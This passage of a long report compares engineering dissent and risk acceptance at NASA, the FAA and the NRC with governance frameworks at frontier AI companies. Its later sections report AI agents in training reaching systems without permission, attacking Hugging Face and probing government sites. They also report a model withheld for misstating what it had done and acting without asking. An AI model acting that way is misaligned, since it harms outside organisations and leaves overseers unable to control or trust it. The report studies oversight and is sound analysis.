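### Who owns a requirement and who accepts the risk

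To illustrate the process, suppose engineers have tested a thruster up to 150°C, and a rule forbids running any thruster hotter than it has been tested. A new analysis predicts that this one will reach 170°C in flight. The project manager wants to fly anyway because more tests would take six months.

A NASA project manager cannot waive a rule that belongs to the engineering authority. He has to ask the engineer who holds that authority on his project, and she may refuse. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, written for the 2007 rules, state that her direction on such a requirement binds the program. The manager can accept her answer or ask for a review by more senior people in both engineering and management. The dispute then rises one level at a time until the engineer and manager at some level agree or it reaches the administrator.

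Even after a waiver is granted, someone must accept the remaining risk. NPR 7120.5, NASA's rules for spaceflight projects, divides this responsibility among several people. The technical authorities must formally concur, which includes agreeing that the risk is acceptable. If the risk is to people, they or someone who speaks for them must consent to it. The program or project manager then formally accepts the risk and remains responsible for the mission. NASA's engineers therefore have a veto, which the manager can appeal. The crew's consent fills the gap that Luegenbiehl and Davis identified in the Challenger case, provided that someone has described the risk to the crew correctly.

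People without technical authority can also object. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), a presentation on the rules, defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone judges "not in the best interests of NASA" and important enough to need a timely review by higher management. The dissenter can take it as far as the administrator, and the technical authorities are responsible for guiding it there. NASA called this a "dissenting opinion" until 2020. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explain that under the older rules, a disagreement counted only if the person specifically asked NASA to record and resolve it, so raising a concern in a meeting was not enough.

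In May 2026, NASA reorganized the top of this structure. According to the agency's announcement, reproduced in NASA Watch's *NASA Announces Realignment to Accelerate Mission Delivery*, the associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, also became chief engineer, and the directorates that run missions now report directly to the administrator instead of to him. The chief engineer therefore has a higher rank but remains outside the direct chain of command for missions. He also has a general manager's job, which includes running the field centers, so he has both engineering and management responsibilities, as Lund did.

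### Starliner and the decision to bring a crew home

NASA's investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule is a good test of the process because it covers two decisions about the same thrusters. Starliner took the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station in June 2024, on a test flight that should have lasted eight to ten days. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes in detail the 312-page report that NASA released in February 2026. Five thrusters failed on the approach. Controllers had to recover some of them before the capsule could move forward to dock, and they recovered four.

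The first decision was to launch with a crew. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight, in 2019, had shown that the heat around the thrusters might exceed what they were qualified for. The investigators wrote that NASA mischaracterized how severe the danger was by accepting this risk for the crewed flight without resolving it. Earlier inquiries had often stopped short of a cause, applied a fix, or accepted a failure as an unexplained anomaly, which closely resembles the drift that Vaughan found in the history of the O-rings.

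NASA's rules required the technical authorities to concur in accepting that risk, so they presumably reviewed it and concurred. Their review caught so little partly because NASA knew too little about Starliner, which it had bought under a fixed-price contract while deliberately limiting its involvement in the design. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said this approach left NASA without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". Engineers with the right to withhold consent have little basis for using it if they cannot see the data that would justify doing so. Similarly, the crew, Wilmore and Williams, could consent only to the danger as NASA then understood it.

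Over the summer NASA had to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in the capsule. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from line engineers to senior managers. Some believed NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Some also felt that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, were lobbying for the vehicle when they presented data. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the decision was made at one.

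Formal dissent did not fit this situation well. Russ DeLoach, NASA's chief of safety, said in 2024 that there had been nothing to dissent from earlier in the debate. According to The Space Review, people were being asked whether they had enough data to decide, and most thought they needed a little more work. An engineer who believes for six weeks that a discussion is heading the wrong way has no decision to appeal. The process works best for a dispute like the one about the thruster at 170°C, which had a requirement, a request and an answer.

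NASA could have declared a mishap soon after Starliner docked, which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation, but it did not. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that advises NASA and Congress, later found that this had left "risk ownership and the decision-making authority" unclear for a long time, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Isaacman attributed the failure to declare a mishap to concern for the program's reputation, Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* reports. NASA at first let the Commercial Crew Program investigate itself, which Isaacman called "inconsistent with NASA safety culture" in remarks quoted by Wattles (2026) in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*.

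NASA decided in August 2024 to bring the Starliner capsule back empty, and officials said the decision was unanimous. Wilmore and Williams went home in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in space. Another thruster failed during Starliner's return, and the investigators concluded that losing the one remaining backup would have killed a crew. The people who opposed a crewed return had therefore been worried about a real danger.

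This is the best evidence that NASA's engineers are better placed than Lund's were. Boeing and a large NASA program wanted one answer, and after a long argument NASA gave the other. It is less clear that the formal process led to that decision. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes one person who told the investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed," and another who said that managers filtered out input that was not "aligned with the desired outcome". Both are unnamed, and the quotations don't show how many colleagues felt the same. But a right of dissent protects only those who use it, and at least one engineer or manager had stopped speaking up.

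Outsiders found the trouble hard to see at the time. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, described the crucial 2024 meeting as "a tense technical discussion" without yelling, but the investigators heard about yelling in meetings. The safety panel commended NASA's handling of the mission in its annual report in early 2025 (Tribou, *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*) but changed its view within a year.

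The investigators named three root causes. As a customer, NASA had been too hands-off to learn enough about the capsule. It also wanted two companies able to fly crews so much that it accepted more risk to keep the second. Finally, Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during the design. Schedule pressure made things worse, as the program spent 41 of the 60 months before the crewed flight within six months of a planned launch date. In a 2026 report, NASA's inspector general likewise blamed overconfidence, unrealistic schedules and NASA's poor knowledge of the vehicle, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026).

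NASA replaced two of its top spaceflight leaders soon after the investigators' report came out. NASA acknowledged that the safety panel, in its report for 2025, had listed technical authority among the interconnected sources of the agency's biggest challenges. CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026) reports that by late September 2026 the agency was planning another Starliner test without a crew.

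### Company engineers who act for the regulator

Aircraft certification relies on engineers who are much closer to the manufacturer. The FAA has to confirm that a new airliner meets its safety rules, but it has far too few engineers to check every part. It therefore authorizes the manufacturer to do some of this work under its supervision, an arrangement called an Organization Designation Authorization. The manufacturer selects employees, known as unit members, to approve particular items on the FAA's behalf, and continues to pay them.

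There are good reasons for a regulator to delegate approvals to a manufacturer's engineers. A Boeing engineer who has worked on flight controls for twenty years knows where the weak points are, and Starliner showed the risks of a government agency lacking such knowledge. A unit member can also refuse approval while a design is still fairly easy to change. But she represents the regulator to the people who decide her next promotion, so delegation depends on her being able to refuse approval without harming her career.

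Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave false readings. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the delegated engineers who responded, 39 percent perceived possible undue pressure and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

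The failure also involved information that did not reach the FAA. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. The committee found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. It also found that Boeing did not share this with the FAA, although some of the company's engineers with delegated FAA authority knew. An engineer may have the authority to refuse approval but not see it as her duty to tell the regulator what she has learned. The FAA had also delegated so much of the work that it did not fully understand what MCAS could do.

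Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects as unit members and makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a maker of large airliners to interfere with their work. The act also created an expert panel to examine companies that hold these authorizations, according to Forecast International's *ODA Review Panel Issues Report on Boeing’s Safety Culture* (2024).

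The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and a review of over 4,000 pages of company documents. According to the report, which the FAA published, senior managers saw Boeing's safety culture differently from the rest of the company. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted they could report problems openly without retaliation. The Air Current reports that Boeing had by then reorganized how it managed its unit members, and that the panel agreed this left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. According to remarks from a Senate hearing that April, published by Senator Cantwell's office (2024), the reorganization was welcome but interference was still occurring.

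The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, according to its September update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The FAA has also used its power to take back delegated work. From 2019 its own inspectors issued the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA can compare the two sets of weeks to see whether Boeing's staff are more lenient than its own. It has corrected the delegated system but kept it, renewing Boeing's authorization for three years from June 2025.

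### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

NRC engineers work for the regulator, so their objections are mostly to decisions by their own managers. The agency gives them two formal ways to object. An employee asked to agree to a draft document can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has an established position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion on a technical, legal or policy question. The NRC explains the distinction in a 2020 poster. Staff can also take a concern to any manager under an open-door policy.

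A differing opinion goes to a senior manager, who appoints a small panel to examine it. In November 2008, for example, Eric Leeds, director of the NRC office that regulates reactors, named three people to review an objection to how NRC staff were closing a long-running safety issue (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). The issue was whether debris could clog the pumps that cool a reactor after a pipe breaks. After a panel reports its conclusions, the senior manager decides, and the person who objected can appeal. Filing an objection does not suspend the agency's position, but a successful objection can change it.

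One reactor's license let it run for up to 10 days with one emergency generator out of service. After a generator was badly damaged, the owner asked the NRC for up to 21 days, and then up to 62. The NRC agreed, and staff members filed differing opinions. *NRC's Decision Making*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticizes the agency, points out that those who object can nominate one member of the review panel, but that the director of the reactor office had the final say in this case. That office had granted the extensions. A fair-minded director might still reverse his staff, but he would be judging his own organization's work.

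The other difficulty is that reviews can take too long. The directive in force in 2004 allowed 120 days to settle an ordinary case and longer for complex ones, and provided separately for urgent dangers. For the damaged generator, 120 days was almost twice the longest extension the owner had requested, so even a review that met the limit could have ended after the danger had passed. The current directive, which the NRC (2023) approved in July 2023, added a rapid resolution process and new timeliness goals. It also lets deputy office directors decide cases and senior technical advisers chair panels.

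The NRC has reviewed the program repeatedly. Its inspector general audited it in 2000, and in 2001 a special panel that included senior managers and a union representative examined its effectiveness. A later internal NRC review collected staff concerns about both formal routes and drafted changes to address the most common ones. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) describes a June 2025 workshop attended by former commissioners, senior leaders and staff, where one of the four sessions was about improving the process for differing opinions. These efforts suggest that the NRC takes dissent seriously but has had trouble making the process work to its staff's satisfaction.

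According to the poster, staff at the NRC, which has several thousand employees, filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019. This low number doesn't show whether the process works, because it could mean that people settle most disagreements informally, as the NRC hopes, or that they expect trouble if they file.

### Comparing the three designs

| | NASA technical authority | FAA delegation | NRC differing professional opinion |
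|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers can do | Withhold consent that the program needs | Refuse to approve an item for the FAA | Record a dissent and obtain a review |
| Whether an objection stops the decision | Yes, until someone higher overrules it | Yes, for that item | No |
| Who controls pay and promotion | The engineer's home organization, outside the program | The manufacturer | The NRC's own managers |
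| Who signs for the risk | The program manager, with the engineers' concurrence and the crew's consent | Unit members sign that items meet the rules; the FAA certifies the aircraft | The NRC manager responsible for the decision |
| Protects best against | Managers who waive their own requirements | A regulator too ignorant of the design | A minority view disappearing from the record |
| Main weakness | Engineers may lack data or stop objecting | The employer can press its engineers or keep facts from the FAA | The review may come too late, before a manager with a stake in the answer |

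Applying each arrangement to Lund's situation at Thiokol shows how they differ. If Lund had held technical authority on NASA's model, Mason could not have told him to put on his management hat, because Lund would have worked in a different line of command. Mason would have had to appeal, and someone senior at NASA would have learned that night that the engineers opposed the launch. As an FAA unit member, Lund would have had the same power to refuse, but he would have reported to almost the same boss. A differing professional opinion would have let Boisjoly put his objection on file, and a panel might have agreed with him that spring, after the launch.

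Required consent from engineers whom the program does not pay is therefore the strongest of these protections when a dangerous decision is imminent. It is weaker earlier, because engineers will use a veto only against a danger they recognize, and Lund's engineers, NASA's Starliner engineers and the FAA all had to judge something about which they lacked important information. The FAA's delegation is better in this respect because its unit members work at the manufacturer, where the information is. The obvious improvement is to keep them there but have them report to someone outside the company.

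The NRC's process is the weakest of the three at stopping an action, but its four-month review can still correct a decision that may stand for years, such as tolerating debris near a reactor's pumps or eroded seals on a rocket. After NASA decided to keep flying despite the erosion, Thiokol's engineers had five months in which a written dissent could have reached someone with the authority to ground the shuttle.

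## Who decides on training and release in AI companies

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it trains or releases a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems). The engineers who build these models therefore have only as much authority as their employers give them. The companies describe that authority in frontier safety frameworks, published rules that state what dangerous capabilities they test for, what safeguards those capabilities trigger and who decides. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published the first framework, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

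### OpenAI's advisers and its chief executive

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sets out its procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

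Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests and collect the results in a report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads it and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model is "High" if it would significantly increase existing dangers, and "Critical" if it would create an unprecedented kind of threat. Staff then write a second report on the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards would prevent it and how much risk would remain. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The head of preparedness, a senior employee, leads the technical work, according to a job listing described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025).

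OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. He may decide without the advisory group, which has no veto and, according to the framework, no power to "filibuster". He or his designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who decides the group's position when it needs a final decision. At NASA, by contrast, a program manager needs the consent of an engineer whom the program does not pay.

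OpenAI's procedure improves on Thiokol's in one way, by making one person responsible for accepting the risk. That person cannot say afterward that he merely passed on what the engineers had told him. At Thiokol, Kilminster relied on Lund, and Lund relied on Mason, so each man could feel that the judgment belonged partly to someone else.

OpenAI's board of directors can overrule the chief executive. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight body, as *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, who previously worked on AI standards for the US government. The committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision and order a different one, but the committee has to learn of a problem in time for the board to act. The framework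 does not require the chief executive to wait for the committee after he rejects his advisers' recommendation.

Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation. They may also report concerns about how the company applies the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate possible violations. It does not promise a fresh technical review to an engineer who thinks that everyone followed the rules but reached the wrong answer, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a differing professional opinion process for such cases.

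### Two signatures at Anthropic and councils at Google

Under the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly made the final decision on whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards were in place. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. The officer was responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, which included approving training and deployment decisions. Staff could report violations to the officer anonymously. A rule that requires two people to agree gives each of them a veto unless another rule settles disagreements.

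The third version, in force since February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic has also updated its policy on reporting violations, which now offers more channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. The informal option should help engineers who are uneasy but not certain, because asking a question takes less courage than making an accusation.

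The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives the decision to committees. DeepMind's staff test a model against set levels of dangerous capability. If the model reaches one, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model can go on general release only after "the appropriate corporate governance body" finds the safety case adequate. The February 2025 version gives three internal councils as examples, including an AGI Safety Council. An outsider cannot tell from this who decides, or whether a more senior executive could overrule them.

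| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version described | April 2025 | Version 2, replaced in February 2026 | 2025 |
| Who gathers evidence | Preparedness staff, sometimes with outside testers | Evaluation staff, with comments from inside and outside experts | Evaluation staff |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the capability and safeguards reports | Staff who write the safety case |
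| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance body, such as an internal council |
| Who can overrule | Board of directors | The board and the trust hear of a decision before it takes effect | Not specified |
| What happens to dissent | Employees can report concerns, and the company investigates possible violations | Employees can report violations anonymously to the officer | No route described |

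### Training, internal use and release

Thiokol had to make one decision about one morning's launch, but an AI company makes at least three decisions about each model: whether to train it, let staff use it and release it. A model can do damage long before release because companies now train and test agents, AI systems that take many steps on their own and can act on other computers.

OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks differ by stage. Once a model reaches High capability, the company must protect it against theft during development. It must add safeguards against the model acting against people's wishes before large-scale internal deployment, and safeguards against malicious users before release. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

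OpenAI's framework applies mainly to finished models, covering planned releases and powerful agents for internal use. It covers an unfinished model only if OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that developing it could pose a severe risk. OpenAI can therefore start a training run without a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group unless it has already predicted such a risk.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, and it described new practices in November. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model goes through research, internal deployment and external deployment, and needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage. The company now trains frontier models without live access to the internet. This is a minimum-first rule like those Davis attributes to engineers, because nobody weighs the benefits of internet access against the danger each time. The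 2025 framework requires a review with the Safety Advisory Group for a release, but OpenAI now writes only that its judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group.

OpenAI has also built a way to stop research models quickly. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November post, the longest time between a stop command and the end of a model's output is 35 seconds. This speed matters only if someone has the authority to give the command and knows when to give it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call the ability to stop a model technical control, and the authority and knowledge to use that ability institutional control.

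OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), covers the company's legal duties. It defines a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. A model that might help someone kill 500 people would meet this threshold but not the older framework's threshold for severe harm. The newer framework applies to released models, but only "in some cases" to models that OpenAI uses internally.

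OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. This puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. Lund faced the opposite demand, to prove that launching was unsafe. OpenAI's practice covers only how capable a model is, so whether the safeguards are good enough and how much risk to accept remain matters of judgment.

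### How the frameworks compare with other dangerous industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

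The companies scored badly on having an executive dedicated to risk, with a median of zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. OpenAI has a clear rule that its chief executive accepts the risk, but the criterion requires an executive whose main job is risk, and a chief executive also has to think about revenue, customers and rivals.

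Rules for stopping were also weak. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The lack of a defined risk tolerance is the more serious gap for engineers, because an engineer who objects to a release needs a standard to point to, and Thiokol's engineers lacked one for the O-rings. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this difficulty to the fact that most AI-specific standards date from before frontier models and experts have not reached a stable consensus on new ones.

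The low scores do not prove that the companies behave badly. Stelling and her colleagues assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and they acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment. Their benchmark also comes from industries with decades of practice. But the field's immaturity explains low scores on governance less well than low scores on the science, because a company can appoint a risk officer without a breakthrough in AI research. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on each governance criterion would have scored 75 percent, while the median was 20 percent.

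### A warning that engineers did not recognize

Companies can apply these procedures only to a danger that somebody has noticed. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing reached systems they had no permission to use, and in July they attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a report by a United Nations panel, write that the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

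This looks more like the early history of the O-rings than the night before the launch. Soot behind a seal also showed that something had happened which the design did not allow, and engineers had an explanation each time. OpenAI's framework includes a fast track for urgent new information about a model's safety, but someone has to realize that the information is urgent. An engineer who sees strange traffic and takes it for a minor fault has no reason to ask the Safety Advisory Group to stop anything.

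The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, describes the same weeks more harshly, alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Ignoring signs and missing them call for different remedies. If managers ignored a warning from engineers, the engineers needed more authority. If the engineers missed the signs themselves, they would not have used a veto, and they needed better monitoring and a habit of treating unexplained events as serious until someone had explained them.

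### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI twice stopped training work in the months after the attack. In August it paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that this pause lasted two weeks and covered training for models close to deployment. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run and many research projects involving cyberattacks or a new model called Astra.

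OpenAI gave mainly technical reasons for the changes. Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and much of the work had to wait until it met a tougher security standard. The company added that the changes were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke publicly about the urgency of better safety practices, which suggests that technical leaders had a say, although he may have been explaining a decision that others made.

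OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards that this required. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. It had had about a month to prepare, having warned in early August that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI both set the minimum standard for a Critical model and judged that Astra's safeguards met it, which is the arrangement that the Columbia investigators told NASA to end.

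The September pause was broader. After a model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. This condition put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue, as should have happened at Thiokol.

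OpenAI has since cited the pause as evidence that it will accept a commercial loss for safety. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian report from around the start of December, describes OpenAI's claim that it stopped despite losing ground to competitors. The pause is better evidence than a policy document because OpenAI gave something up by pausing. But 11 days is short compared with the two-year delay that NASA refused when it kept flying with eroded seals, so the pause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety required stopping for a year.

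### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

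This is the closest case in the AI industry to Lund's first answer, before Mason spoke to him. Technical staff found a problem, a technical leader gave their reasons in public, and the company did not go ahead with the release. Under the framework, the decision would have belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his designee, but the Journal's account attributes it only to the company.

Unlike Jain, Altman described the decision as a normal business one, saying in a television interview that the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, because a model that lies about its work fails a safety standard and is also a poor product. A manager who cared only about customers might have cancelled it too. As with the textbook's unsafe valve, the engineer's rule and the manager's rule give the same answer, so nobody can tell which one led to the cancellation.

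OpenAI also gave up fairly little with the cancellation. Astra had been on the market for less than a month, and OpenAI planned to train further versions from the same underlying model. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted, rivals had already matched and only engineers considered unsafe.

Outsiders may not learn about such a case. OpenAI commits to publishing its test results and its reasons for major deployments, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or when the chief executive has rejected one. Outsiders therefore cannot count how often he has overruled his advisers, even from a record of releases and cancellations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November. Their published findings may eventually reveal more.

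### Anthropic's pauses and the pledge it removed

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation records and found three similar incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' live systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic said in an August 2026 post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

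GovAI explains that in the first version of its policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the February rewrite removed this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

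Freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty to pause. Lund was also free to refuse. Under the original pledge, an engineer who thought the safeguards inadequate only had to make that technical case, and the policy then determined what the company had to do. Under the new rule, she would also have to win an argument about how far ahead the company was, which executives know more about than she does. The pledge was a minimum-first rule, but the new rule makes the decision depend partly on the market.

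Anthropic's change can be defended in a way that Mason's speech about the future of Thiokol could not, because Thiokol had no rival waiting to launch the same seven astronauts on a less safe rocket. If a careful AI company stops while careless ones continue, it may lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, a difficulty that Rosenbacke and colleagues consider central to the whole industry. A competitor's position can therefore matter to public safety as well as to profit. But both are reasons to continue, so a company that wants to keep going can sincerely believe that it is acting for the sake of safety.

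OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but under tighter conditions. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly that it is lowering its requirements and remain more protective than the other developer.

A hypothetical example shows what the last condition allows. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and a rival with an equally capable model blocks 90 percent. OpenAI could drop to 91 percent and still be the more protective company, but 90 of every 1,000 such requests would get through instead of 10. OpenAI could argue that this hardly matters, because an attacker it turned away would use the rival's model. The argument has some force in each case, but if every company reasons this way,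 the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, a danger that Stelling and colleagues also point out. Thiokol's engineers also used a relative limit when they compared each damaged seal with the worst damage that had already occurred.

### What the law requires of these decisions

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes their internal governance and how they review risks when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not specify who must make that decision or what level of risk is too high.

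A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to write vaguely, because a promise to "consider" halting development at a stated threshold is much harder to break than a promise to halt.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to officers and directors every quarter. An engineer who works on something else and notices a danger may have to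 rely on California's more general whistleblower law. The engineers who saw odd traffic in May might or might not have qualified for SB 53's protections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a legal minimum that courts would have had to interpret. The final act instead follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Employees in New York can use the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

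The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating who does what in AI companies. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for overseeing serious risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is adequate. They also agree not to retaliate against workers who report concerns about such risks to the authorities, and to go ahead with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. But the code regulates only the procedure, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

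OpenAI's directors also have a duty to consider only the company's mission, which is that advanced AI should benefit all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and needed the agreement of two state attorneys general to restructure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, and it considers this one the most important.

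This duty resembles Davis's rule for engineers because it excludes a kind of reason instead of giving it less weight. It is looser in one respect, since a director who thinks humanity would gain a great deal from an early release may still weigh that gain against the danger. The duty falls on directors, but the chief executive makes the first decision. Altman held both positions when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so whether he is acting as a director or as chief executive is partly a legal question.

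California's lawsuit against OpenAI may test how far a company's published rules bind it. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, put growth ahead of safety, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and argues in part that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely.

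No court has yet tested these allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), OpenAI says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. It also says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if its rivals have the same problem, that would not settle whether OpenAI followed its own policies. To decide that, a court might have to examine who inside the company knew about the danger, whom they told and who chose to continue.

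## Whether engineers, executives or outsiders should decide in AI companies

OpenAI's rules give its chief executive the final decision on a release, and Google DeepMind's give it to a committee. Neither set of rules distinguishes between the different decisions a company makes about a model. The criteria in *Engineering Ethics* reserve for engineers any decision that needs their expertise or affects public safety. Applying these criteria to each decision separately makes it fairly clear who should make most of them.

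### Five decisions about a model

| Decision | Who should make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What to charge for the model | Managers | It affects revenue and customers and seldom touches a safety standard |
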